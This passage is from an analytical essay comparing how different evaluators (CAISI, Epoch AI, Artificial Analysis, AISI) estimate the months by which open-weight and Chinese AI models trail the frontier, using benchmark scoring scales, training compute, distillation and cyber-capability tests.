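A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves the task half the time. It succeeds 73% of the time if its ability is one unit above the difficulty, and 27% of the time if it is one unit below. CAISI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together by finding the values that best fit the observed results.

Differences in the number of tasks per benchmark could easily distort the fit. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) lists 489 problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and 55 in the PUMaC mathematics contest. If every problem counted equally, the software test would carry almost nine times the weight of the contest. CAISI instead gives equal weight to each domain, and to each benchmark within a domain. Among the nine benchmarks in five domains reported in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the only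 cyber test carries a fifth of the weight and each of the three mathematics contests carries a fifteenth.

Under this formula, the odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty δ cancels out, and the ratio of their odds is e^(θ₁ − θ₂). A given gap in ability therefore means the same ratio of odds on every task.

CAISI reports abilities in points modelled on Elo ratings, which chess players use. On this scale, 400 points mean tenfold odds:

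ratio of odds = 10^(gap in points / 400)

One unit of θ is about 174 points. The zero point is arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty does not change the predictions.

### What 460 points mean

In CAISI's May 2026 results, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 10^1.15, or about 14, times V4's. How much lower V4's chance of success is depends on how hard the task is for GPT-5.5.

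| GPT-5.5's chance | GPT-5.5's odds | V4's odds | V4's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99 | 7.0 | 88% |
| 90% | 9 | 0.64 | 39% |
| 50% | 1 | 0.07 | 7% |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.008 | 0.8% |

On routine work the two models may look much alike, while on tasks that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4 nearly always fails.

Calculating the odds ratio from benchmark averages gives a smaller number, because averaging over easy and hard tasks hides much of the difference between the models. Suppose GPT-5.5 solves half of a benchmark's tasks 99% of the time and the other half 57% of the time, for an average of 78%. By the formula, V4 would solve the two halves 88% and 9% of the time, for an average of 48%. Those averages imply a ratio of less than 4, although the ratio is 14 on every task. The two models' PortBench scores, 78% and 44%, likewise imply a ratio of only 4.5.

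Each ability estimate has a 95% margin of error of ±28 points. If the two errors are independent, the gap is 460 ± 40 points, and the ratio is between about 11 and 18. These ranges cover only the statistical error on CAISI's own tests, and using different tests could change the result much more.

### How CAISI read off eight months

CAISI plotted ability against release date and fitted trend lines to the models that had set a record. On that chart, the American frontier is roughly eight months ahead of the Chinese one. CAISI also found that V4 performed about as well as GPT-5. V4 came out on 24 April 2026, 260 days (8.5 months) after GPT-5, so this comparison gives about the same lag as the trend lines.

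A trend line assumes that the frontier advances steadily over the whole period, whereas interpolation assumes this only between two neighbouring releases. Using a trend line keeps one unusually good or bad model from determining the lag, but the lag between the lines may not match that of any actual model.

CAISI did not publish GPT-5's score in points, so readers cannot tell whether V4 scored slightly above or slightly below it. Under the first-above convention, the count starts at GPT-5 and the lag is 8.5 months if V4 scored below it, but if V4 scored above it, the count starts at the next American record and the lag is shorter. If GPT-5's score was close to V4's 800 points, American models gained roughly 460 points in 8.5 months, or about 54 a month. At that rate, the 28-point margin on V4's score equals about half a month of progress.

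In July CAISI matched GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, to GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a lag of about six months. That is two months shorter than the lag it estimated for V4 in May, but the two evaluations used different scales. In May abstract reasoning had a fifth of the weight, and V4 trailed badly on that domain's test, ARC-AGI-2. The July result used fifteen benchmarks from four domains and left out abstract reasoning. Some of open-weight models' apparent gain may therefore come from dropping a domain in which Chinese models were weak.

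### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI grew out of the method of Ho and colleagues, who worked at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. They model a benchmark's overall score rather than the result on each task, because many benchmarks publish nothing finer:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which describes how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A model scores 50% when C equals D. The slope depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If all the tasks are about equally hard, a small increase in capability takes a model from failing nearly all of them to solving nearly all of them, whereas scores rise slowly if the tasks vary widely.

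Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates this with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, a model has to gain about 35 ECI points for its expected score to rise from 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI, an earlier version of ARC-AGI-2 with a slope of 0.21, it has to gain only 13. When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Someone comparing raw scores would therefore think that a model tested on ARC-AGI had improved far more than one tested on WeirdML, even if both had gained the same 10 points.

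Benchmark scores alone don't determine the scale's zero point or unit. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does adding the same constant to every capability and difficulty. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. An 8-point gap is therefore two fifths of the distance between those two models.

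According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, 5 points at the index's launch roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon, METR's measure of the length of tasks a model can handle. By that rule, a model 8 points ahead could handle tasks about three times as long. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, while the median for single benchmarks with enough data to compare was 62%.

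Ho and colleagues fitted the model by least squares, choosing the values that minimise the squared errors in the predicted scores. The current ECI uses a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope. An AI model needs at least four benchmark results between 10% and 90% to get an ECI score, because results near the floor or ceiling give little information about its exact capability.

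Epoch AI fits all models' scores together, so a new benchmark result can change the scores of models that nobody has retested. In its October 2025 table, o3 scored 144.2 at its highest reasoning setting. In its May 2026 table, which gave each model one score for all its settings, o3 scored 147.3. GPT-5 scored 150 in both, so the gap between the two models shrank from 5.8 points to 2.7. In October, Epoch AI had described the average gap between open and closed models, around 7 points, as similar to the gap between o3 and GPT-5. Anyone estimating the lag should take the leader's and the follower's scores from the same edition of the table, and be wary of comparing score gaps between editions.

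### From ECI scores to months

Epoch AI calculated its average lag for 1 January to 28 May 2026 in five steps:

1. Take a day in the period and find the open-weight model with the highest ECI score by that date.
2. Draw a new set of benchmark scores at random from the full set, so that some scores appear more than once and others not at all. Refit the whole index to this new set, and repeat many times. Statisticians call this bootstrap resampling.
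3. Compare the open-weight model with each past frontier model in every refit. If it comes out ahead in at least 5% of them, treat it as having caught up.
4. Find the latest date on which the frontier model was one that the open-weight model had caught up with. The number of days since then is that day's lag.
5. Average the lags over all the days.

The comparison in step 3 always takes both scores from the same refit because the scores share much of their error. If a random draw leaves out several hard mathematics results, it may shift both models' scores in the same direction, and the difference between them will change less than either score. Checking only whether two published intervals overlap ignores this shared error.

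This gives the average lag of four months, or six without the 5% allowance. The score gap can be measured without such a rule. For instance, it rose from 6.1 points to 7.8 when GPT-5.5 Pro came out on 23 April 2026. Over the whole period it averaged 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11.

Under the 5% rule, poorer data make the measured lag shorter. Suppose the difference between two models' scores has a normally distributed error with a standard error of 2 points. The open-weight model will then be ahead in at least 5% of the refits, and so count as having caught up, if its estimated deficit is no more than 3.3 points. With a standard error of 4 points, it could trail by 6.6 points and still count. Running fewer tests would therefore make open-weight models seem closer to the frontier without their being any better. The four-month figure is useful for identifying which closed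 models the data cannot clearly separate from the best open-weight one, but the six-month figure is better for estimating the level that model has most likely reached.

The score gap provides a check on both. According to Epoch AI, the ECI frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, a gap of 8 points corresponds to about seven months, and the interval of 7 to 11 points to six to nine months. Epoch AI's own comparison gives a similar lag. It likened the 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out 8.5 months apart.

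### Kimi K2.6 under three conventions

Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and Epoch AI scored it at 151.6. That score is between those of two closed models that had set records, GPT-5 (150.0 on 7 August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5 on 18 November 2025).

Under the last-beaten convention, the lag runs from GPT-5's release and is 256 days, or 8.4 months. Under the first-above convention, it runs from Gemini 3 Pro's release and is 153 days, or 5.0 months. Kimi K2.6's score is 46% of the way from GPT-5's to Gemini 3 Pro's, so the interpolated lag starts 48 days into the 103 days between those releases, on 24 September 2025, and is 6.8 months.

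But another record-setter came out in between. Epoch AI's table gives GPT-5 Pro, released on 7 October 2025, a score of 150.2.

| Convention | Lag without GPT-5 Pro | Lag with GPT-5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Last-beaten | 8.4 months | 6.4 months |
| Interpolated | 6.8 months | 5.8 months |
| First-above | 5.0 months | 5.0 months |

GPT-5 Pro beat the record by 0.2 points, but the 90% interval for its score runs from 146.9 to 157.7, so we can't be confident that it was better than GPT-5. Yet including it shortens the last-beaten lag by two months and the interpolated lag by one. Anyone using either convention could reasonably ignore records broken by less than the error in the scores, provided they set that rule before looking at the results.

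Epoch AI's 5% rule could give a shorter lag than any in the table. GPT-5.2 Pro, with 154.2 points, was the frontier model from 11 December 2025 until 5 February 2026. If Kimi K2.6 scored higher than GPT-5.2 Pro in at least 5% of the refits, but higher than the leaders released on 5 February in fewer than 5%, the lag would be counted from 5 February and would be 74 days, or 2.4 months.

### How much of the disagreement is convention

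CAISI estimates a lag of eight months and Epoch AI a lag of four, mainly because they convert the score gap into months differently. They nearly agree on the size of the gap itself. CAISI found that V4 performed like GPT-5 when the leader was GPT-5.5, and Epoch AI found an average gap about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Dropping the 5% allowance raises Epoch AI's estimate of the lag from four months to six, and dividing its score gap by the frontier's trend gives seven. So two or three months of the four-month difference between Epoch AI's and CAISI's estimates may come from the rule used to calculate the lag. The Kimi K2.6 example fits this, since its interpolated lag of 5.8 to 6.8 months is one or two months shorter than CAISI's estimate.

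Differences in the models and tests could explain the remaining month or two. CAISI tested V4 partly on private benchmarks, whereas the ECI relies on public results. CAISI also compares Chinese models with American ones, while Epoch AI compares open-weight models with closed ones. When Epoch AI compared Chinese and American models on the ECI, it found an average lag of seven months since 2023. A direct test would need a model scored on both scales, but Epoch AI's May table gives no ECI score for V4.

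However, CAISI's match with GPT-5 measures V4's lag on its release day, when a model's lag is lowest, while Epoch AI averages the lag over every day. A release-day figure from Epoch AI would probably be lower than its average, so differences in the models and tests would have to account for more of the disagreement.

### Fixed-weight averages

Artificial Analysis builds its Intelligence Index more simply, by running a set of tests and averaging the results with weights chosen in advance. Version 4.0 combines ten evaluations of reasoning, coding, general knowledge and work as an agent, according to Open Source For You's *Kimi K2.6 Pushes Open-Weights AI To Within Three Points Of Frontier Models*. Kimi K2.6 scored 54, while Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 tied for the lead at 57.

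Anyone with the component scores and weights can recompute such an average, and a model's score doesn't change when somebody tests a new model. But every model has to take every test. When the tests saturate and the firm replaces them, the new scores aren't comparable with the old ones, so Raschka uses the Progress Index instead.

An average also gives every percentage point equal weight, so going from 50% to 60% on a test raises the index as much as going from 89% to 99%. Under IRT, the first improvement multiplies the odds of success by 1.5 and the second by 12. As a set of tests approaches saturation, the score gap shrinks, even if the leaders are still extending their lead on harder work.

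On 30 April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) described the open-weight models Kimi K2.6, V4 Pro and MiMo V2.5 Pro as comparable in intelligence to the leading closed models at a half to a sixth of the price. The next day, CAISI published its finding that V4 was eight months behind. These two descriptions conflict less than they seem to, because a few points in an average score can represent many months of progress.

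The ECI and the Intelligence Index rank these models in the same order but space them differently. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tie at 57 on the Intelligence Index and are within half a point of one another on the ECI. On the Intelligence Index, Kimi K2.6 is 3 points below these leaders and 3 points above GLM-5.1, another open-weight model, which scored 51. On the ECI, it is about 5 points below the leaders and 1.7 points above GLM-5.1, so no single conversion factor turns gaps on one index into gaps on the other.

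The spacing between scores often doesn't affect a lag measured in months. The last-beaten and first-above conventions depend only on which model scored higher, so two indices that rank all the models identically give identical lags. Only interpolation and trend lines use the distances between scores.

CAISI's method is similar to a weighted average. In a one-parameter IRT model, if two AI models attempt the same tasks, the one with the higher weighted total gets the higher ability estimate, regardless of which tasks it solved. Applying CAISI's weights to its nine published benchmarks gives averages of 83% for GPT-5.5, 71% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 63% for V4, the same order as their Elo points. When models have taken all the same tests, IRT changes the spacing between them but not the ranking that a weighted average would give. IRT is useful mainly when some results are missing.

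Changing the scale tends to affect findings about the size of a gap more than findings about its direction. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, measured capability gaps on the ECI, then repeated the analysis on the Artificial Analysis index and on Elo ratings from Arena, a site where people vote between models' answers. Two of its main results kept the same sign on all three scales, but the thresholds had to change. A cut-off of 12 points on the ECI fell at the same percentile as 5 points on the Artificial Analysis index and about 95 on Arena's scale. Coverage also fell, because only 55% of the 18,574 papers could be scored on the Artificial Analysis index.

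### What a single scale hides

A single number can summarize a model's capability because a model that is good at one kind of test is usually good at others. Ho and colleagues found that their single capability score explained, on average, 71% of the variation in each benchmark's results, among benchmarks with more than 25 scores.

The errors varied by developer and type of task. On SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than expected from its overall score and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, in which models must work out where a photograph was taken, Gemini models did better than expected and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrated on code and Google DeepMind on tasks involving images. The measured lag between models with such different strengths depends heavily on the mix of coding and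 image tests in the scale.

Nobody sets that balance directly on the ECI. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves and entering both would make it count about twice, even though the questions and answers would be the same. In CAISI's set, mathematics would still have a fifth of the total weight if a fourth mathematics contest were added. But CAISI's rule is also partly arbitrary, because someone has to decide what counts as a domain.

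Missing results make uneven abilities harder to handle. If a model is excellent at mathematics and mediocre at everything else, but evaluators have mostly tested it on mathematics, IRT will give it a high general ability and predict good results on tests it never took. With a full set of tests, it would score lower and its measured lag would be longer. A follower whose developer publishes only its best results can therefore appear closer to the frontier than it is. Epoch AI tries to limit the problem by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards.

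The combined lag is an average of the lags in separate domains, weighted towards the domains where the frontier advances fastest. Suppose the frontier gains 40 points a month in coding and 10 in mathematics, and a follower is nine months behind in coding and three in mathematics. The follower's score gaps are 360 and 30 points, which average 195. The combined frontier score rises 25 points a month, so the combined lag is 7.8 months, whereas the simple average of the two lags is 6.

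Evaluators can avoid some of this by fitting a separate scale for each domain. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes indices for software engineering and mathematics, as well as a general index that draws on 41 benchmarks. CAISI fits a separate scale for cyber tasks. On that scale, GLM-5.2 was similar to Claude Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier, while on the overall scale it matched a model released six months earlier.

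## Comparing training compute

A second family of estimates compares training compute instead of test scores. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, carried out while training a model. The compute lag is how long ago the frontier first used as much training compute as the follower uses now. Saturation and contamination can't affect it, because it uses no benchmark, but it can be very different from the capability lag. When DeepSeek V4 Pro came out, it was more than three years behind by compute, while CAISI's tests placed it about eight months behind.

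### Counting the operations

If a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of text it learned from, the count is simple:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For each token (a word or piece of a word), training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. Epoch AI calculates from these figures that the training took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

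Only the parameters a model uses for each token, called active parameters, count toward its training compute. Many recent models have a sparse architecture, called mixture of experts, that sends each token through only part of the network. DeepSeek-V2 has 236 billion parameters but uses 21 billion for any one token, so training it on 8.1 trillion tokens took just 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The alternative is to estimate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the chips' peak speed by the hours they ran and the share of that speed achieved in training. For Llama 3 70B, the estimate from the token count is 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the estimate from the hardware is 9.8 × 10²⁴. Epoch AI's figure of 7.9 × 10²⁴ is the geometric mean of the two. Two reasonable methods can therefore give estimates more than 50% apart, even for a well-documented open-weight model.

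Estimates for closed models require more guesswork. Epoch AI based its estimate for Mistral Large on a rental price per chip, an assumed efficiency of 30%, and a press report that training had cost under €20 million. Its estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a 90% interval from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵. In the May 2026 table, Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-5 "speculative" and gives no figure for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

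Some large training runs may be missing from Epoch AI's data. To find models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI looked for models whose benchmark scores at least matched the lowest score among GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra, which it knew to be above that threshold. This search would miss a model that used that much compute but scored lower. When comparing Chinese training compute with the rest of the world's, Epoch AI also warned that it might have missed more of the Chinese models.

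### From a ratio to a lag

Suppose the largest closed training run grows by a factor of g each year. If the closed frontier now uses C_closed and the follower uses C_open, then:

lag in years = log(C_closed / C_open) / log(g)

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and GPT-4.5, trained with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, on 27 February 2025. Training compute grew 18-fold over those 1.96 years, which gives a growth factor of 4.4 a year. If the endpoint is instead xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025 with a speculative 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the factor is 3.9 a year.

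When GPT-4.5 came out, the largest known open-weight training run was still Llama 3.1 405B, which used a tenth as much compute. If training compute grows by a factor of g = 4.4 a year, the lag was log(10) / log(4.4) = 1.55 years, or about 19 months. It would be 25 months with g at 3 and 17 months with g at 5. Llama had already been out for about seven of the 19 months, so the lag when it was released was closer to 11 months.

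Those 11 months come from a smooth trend, which is more reliable than counting from actual releases. Llama's compute also exceeded the speculative estimate of 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was only a month old, but Epoch AI's table has no figures for GPT-4o or Claude 3 Opus, and either might have used more. The trend's 11-month lag in compute in mid-2024 was close to the lag of about a year in performance that Cottier gave TIME.

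According to *Beyond the Binary*, Epoch AI expected in its 2024 report that the gap between open and closed models would close rapidly. The capability gap narrowed to about three months by October 2025, but open-weight developers achieved this without matching the leaders' training compute. DeepSeek trained V4 Pro with 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of what Meta had used 21 months earlier for Llama 3.1 405B.

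### Why raw compute misleads

V4 Pro's 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP is less than half the estimate for GPT-4, which was 37 months old when V4 came out, so the compute lag is at least 37 months. The interval around the GPT-4 estimate includes V4 Pro's figure, so DeepSeek may not have used less compute, but the lag would still be about three years if the two were equal.

V4 has no ECI score, but other models in Epoch AI's table show how loosely compute and capability go together.

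| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 129.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 139.9 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 137.7 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

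Kimi K2.5 scores 22 points above GPT-4 with about a quarter of the compute. R1 scores slightly above GPT-4.5, which came out five weeks later and took more than 100 times as much compute, although the two scores' uncertainty ranges overlap. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4.5 as OpenAI's best model, took about a sixth of the compute and scored 12 points higher.

Reasoning training accounts for part of this. DeepSeek built R1 by adding reasoning training to an earlier model, V3. This took about 6% more training compute and raised the ECI score by 6.7 points, nearly six months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. Reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer a question, which training compute figures don't include.

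### Effective compute

Effective compute adjusts the raw operation count for improvements in algorithms. If algorithms become *a* times as efficient each year, a developer needs 1/*a* as much compute to reach the same performance a year later. A training run of *C* operations, *t* years after a reference date, then has an effective compute of *C* × *a*ᵗ.

This lets us check whether a follower's compute is consistent with its capability lag. DeepSeek's V4 performed about as well as GPT-5 and came out 8.5 months later. GPT-5 was trained with 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 6.8 times as much as V4. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 each year, 8.5 months of progress would cut it by a factor of 3^0.71, or about 2.2, leaving a factor of 3.1 unexplained. At that rate, algorithmic progress would have taken 21 months to account for the whole difference.

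The remainder depends heavily on the assumed rate:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Explained over 8.5 months | Left to explain |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| 5-fold | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| 10-fold | 5.2 | 1.3 |
| 15-fold | 6.9 | 1.0 |

Estimates of how fast algorithms improve vary widely when they are based on single pairs of models with matching scores. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B reached almost exactly GPT-4's ECI score 15 months later with a seventh of the compute, which implies an improvement of nearly 5-fold a year. Qwen2.5-72B matched Llama 3.1 405B after only 58 days with a fifth of the compute, which implies more than 20,000-fold a year. The second figure is probably so high because Llama used a lot of compute for what it could do, which made it easy to match with less.

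Using the formula also risks circularity, because a rate measured from followers already includes whatever they gained by copying the leader or training on its outputs. Anyone who uses such a rate for a will find little left to explain, but only because a already includes those gains.

### What could fill the gap

The simplest explanation for the factor of 3.1 may be estimation error. The interval for GPT-4's estimate runs from about 2.6 times lower to 2.1 times higher. If the estimate for GPT-5 is equally uncertain, the factor could be anywhere from 1.2, which would leave almost no difference to explain, to 6.5. This range doesn't include any error in V4's figure or in the match between the two models.

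Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) provides a useful test of whether a remainder is real. A technique that helps every developer equally leaves the ratio between the leader's and the follower's compute unchanged, so a real remainder requires a technique that gives more help to developers with less compute.

Sparse architectures save compute. DeepSeek-V2, a sparse model, scored 124.4 on the ECI, slightly above the 122.7 of Llama 3 70B, which uses all of its parameters for every token. DeepSeek-V2 used about an eighth of the compute and was released less than three weeks later. But sparsity could explain V4's efficiency relative to GPT-5 only if GPT-5 is less sparse or uses sparsity less well, and OpenAI has not published GPT-5's architecture.

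Epoch AI found that the amount of training data per active parameter in open-weight models had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. By August 2025, recent models had 20 times the optimal amount under the 2022 Chinchilla scaling laws, which estimate the balance of model size and data that gets the best performance from a fixed amount of training compute. Training a smaller model on more data than this makes it cheaper to run, but gives up some performance for the same training compute. The quantity of data therefore makes the followers' efficiency harder to explain. Better data might help to explain it. Microsoft's Phi-4, which relied heavily on synthetic text, scored 2 points above Llama 3.1 405B with about a fortieth of the compute. Training aimed at the benchmarks would also raise scores, but without the same gain in general ability.

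Followers can also save compute by copying ideas. After OpenAI showed that reasoning models worked, other laboratories knew the approach was worth pursuing, and several built their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and guesses 4 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's o1. If training efficiency triples each year, the four months between o1-preview and R1 explain only a factor of 1.5 in this tenfold gap. The remaining factor of nearly 7 is more than twice the remainder for V4.

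Copying has limits, though. Within seven months, a small academic team came fairly close to matching DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 with perhaps half the compute, but its system scored 80%, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. Even a laboratory that learned every secret of a new model on release day would need to train its own, which might take three months. The leaders can also copy others, especially from open-weight models. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests they cannot simply look up what works.

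### How much distillation shortens the lag

Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, fits the asymmetry test better because the leader has no stronger rival model to learn from. The compute that went into the stronger model helps the follower but does not appear in the follower's total. Epoch AI observes in its notes on Gemini 1.5 Flash, which Google distilled from Gemini 1.5 Pro, that the smaller model implicitly includes the larger one's training compute. Nobody adds Claude's training compute to the total for a Chinese model that may have learned from it.

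Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories have world-class talent but too little compute, and that they keep up by distilling American models on a large scale and exploiting loopholes in US export controls on chips. It has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. Anthropic competes with all three, so its view of their success is not neutral.

A count based on parameters and tokens includes every operation, whether the chips were bought legally, rented abroad or smuggled. Of Anthropic's two explanations, therefore, only distillation can explain why a laboratory needed so little compute, since loopholes affect just how it got the compute it used.

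Epoch AI agrees that distillation matters but thinks it probably cuts the compute needed by several times, less than the tenfold gap in total compute between many followers and the leaders. The evidence is thin, and the estimated reduction depends on the test. DeepSeek's results from distilling R1 into smaller Qwen models implied a reduction of several times on GPQA Diamond and at least a hundredfold on the mathematics test MATH. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 84% on MATH, against 97% for R1, but only 34% on GPQA Diamond, where R1 scored 72% and guessing would score about 25%.

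Broader comparisons point to smaller savings. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of its recipe, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's "mini" models may have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Voters in blind comparisons preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only 56% of the time, though on the ECI the smaller model trails by 4.4 points, about four months of frontier progress.

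Getting enough data does not seem to be the obstacle. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples of some 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens, to distil R1. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. At 10,000 tokens per exchange, that would be 100 billion tokens, 25 times what DeepSeek used.

A compute saving can be converted into time by calculating how long the follower would need to make the same gain through more compute and better algorithms. DeepSeek's training compute grew from 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3 in December 2024 to 9.7 × 10²⁴ for V4, or about 2.3-fold a year. With algorithms improving 3-fold a year, its effective compute grew about 6.8-fold a year. If distillation reduces the compute needed by a factor of k, a developer without it would need log(k) / log(6.8) years to catch up, or log(k) / log(3) years if it cannot get any more compute.

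| Saving from distillation | Extra delay if compute keeps growing | Extra delay if compute is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 4 months | 8 months |
| 3-fold | 7 months | 12 months |
| 10-fold | 14 months | 25 months |

A 3-fold saving from distillation would explain the whole remainder for V4. Without that saving, V4's lag would have been roughly 15 to 20 months instead of about eight. This calculation shows only what distillation could do; DeepSeek may not have saved that much. Errors in the estimate for GPT-5 could also account for the 3-fold factor.

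The true effect may be smaller. Distilled models often do worse outside the tests they were tuned for, so their scores may overstate the saving. Learning to reason across many kinds of task also seems to require large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. A follower has to build and pay for that training itself.

Leaders can also restrict access to their best models, which offers a possible test. If followers catch up mainly through distillation, they should take longer to match an ability found only in restricted models. Mythos Preview was restricted, and an open-weight model still reached its threshold for building exploits within about five months. But followers could have learned from GPT-5.5 instead, which was sold publicly and had made a similar jump in cyber skills.

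## Measuring the lag in cyber and other specific abilities

An overall lag averages over many abilities, and a model can be close to the frontier in one and far from it in another. In July 2026 CAISI placed GLM-5.2 six months behind overall but only four months behind in cyber skills, where it matched the closed model Claude Opus 4.6. On CAISI's private software test, GLM-5.2 scored significantly below Opus 4.6. A security planner who relied on the overall figure would have overestimated the cyber lag by two months.

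In Epoch AI's figures, the cyber lag is instead longer than the overall lag. Epoch AI found an average overall lag of four months between January and May, while Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, put the best open-weight model of October six to seven months behind on cyber skills. The two estimates cover different months and use different counting rules, so the gap between them means little. Still, there is no basis for assuming that the cyber lag is always shorter or always longer than the overall lag.

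Cyber is the best-measured specific ability. Government institutes in Britain, the United States and Japan have tested Z.ai's GLM models, as have several companies.

### Short tasks and a simulated network

AISI's July 2026 study used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). AISI graded the tasks by the experience a person would need: 18 suited a technical person with little security background, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert with over ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

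The second test was The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network with a 32-step attack. The network has about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours to complete the attack. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, and AISI averaged the number of steps completed.

| Open-weight model | Match on short tasks | Lag | Match on the network | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
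| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months | Opus 4.5 | almost 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months | below Sonnet 4.5 | at least 7 months |

On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the February models at all four levels of difficulty. AISI also ran its full suite of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task and found the same matches, so the token limit and the choice of tasks probably made little difference.

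AISI summarised its results as a lag of four to seven months. The four-month figure comes from the short tasks and the seven-month figure from the network, so the range is not a margin of error. It also leaves out how poorly V4 Pro did on the network. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got further despite being seven months older and not at the cyber frontier, so some closed model must have reached V4 Pro's level at least seven months earlier.

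In internal tests, AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It picked the 70 short tasks from the larger suite to compare new models with old ones, which suggests that the 2025 figures are also based mainly on short tasks. If so, the like-for-like lag has fallen from six to ten months down to four or five. The network result of almost seven months is within the old range, so it is not evidence that the lag on long attacks has shrunk.

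AISI is less confident in the network result because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks, although its other networks gave broadly similar results. Another reason is that when a model stalls partway through, the record of its progress does not show whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long task. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then got stuck. Both kinds of test may slightly underestimate the open-weight models because AISI did not tune its setup to maximize their performance.

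CAISI's estimate that GLM-5.2 trails the frontier by four months in cyber makes AISI's figure for the short tasks more credible. CAISI used different tests, including a set of 285 difficult security puzzles, and independently matched GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6. Four months at release is probably the best-supported estimate of cyber lag for any open-weight model so far.

### From GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3

CAISI's other main cyber test is ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University. It covers 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a flawed version of V8 and has to build the most powerful working exploit it can. A program runs the exploit and checks for 16 signs of how much control it gained. Several evaluators have used this test, so it offers a way to track three open-weight models released within about ten weeks of one another.

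| Model | Access | CAISI, July | AISI and CAISI, July | Japan's AI Safety Institute, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | 21% | 24% | 21% |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | – | 32% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38% | – | 33% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 41% | – | – |
| GLM-5.3 | Open-weight | – | – | 52% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed, restricted | 57% | – | – |

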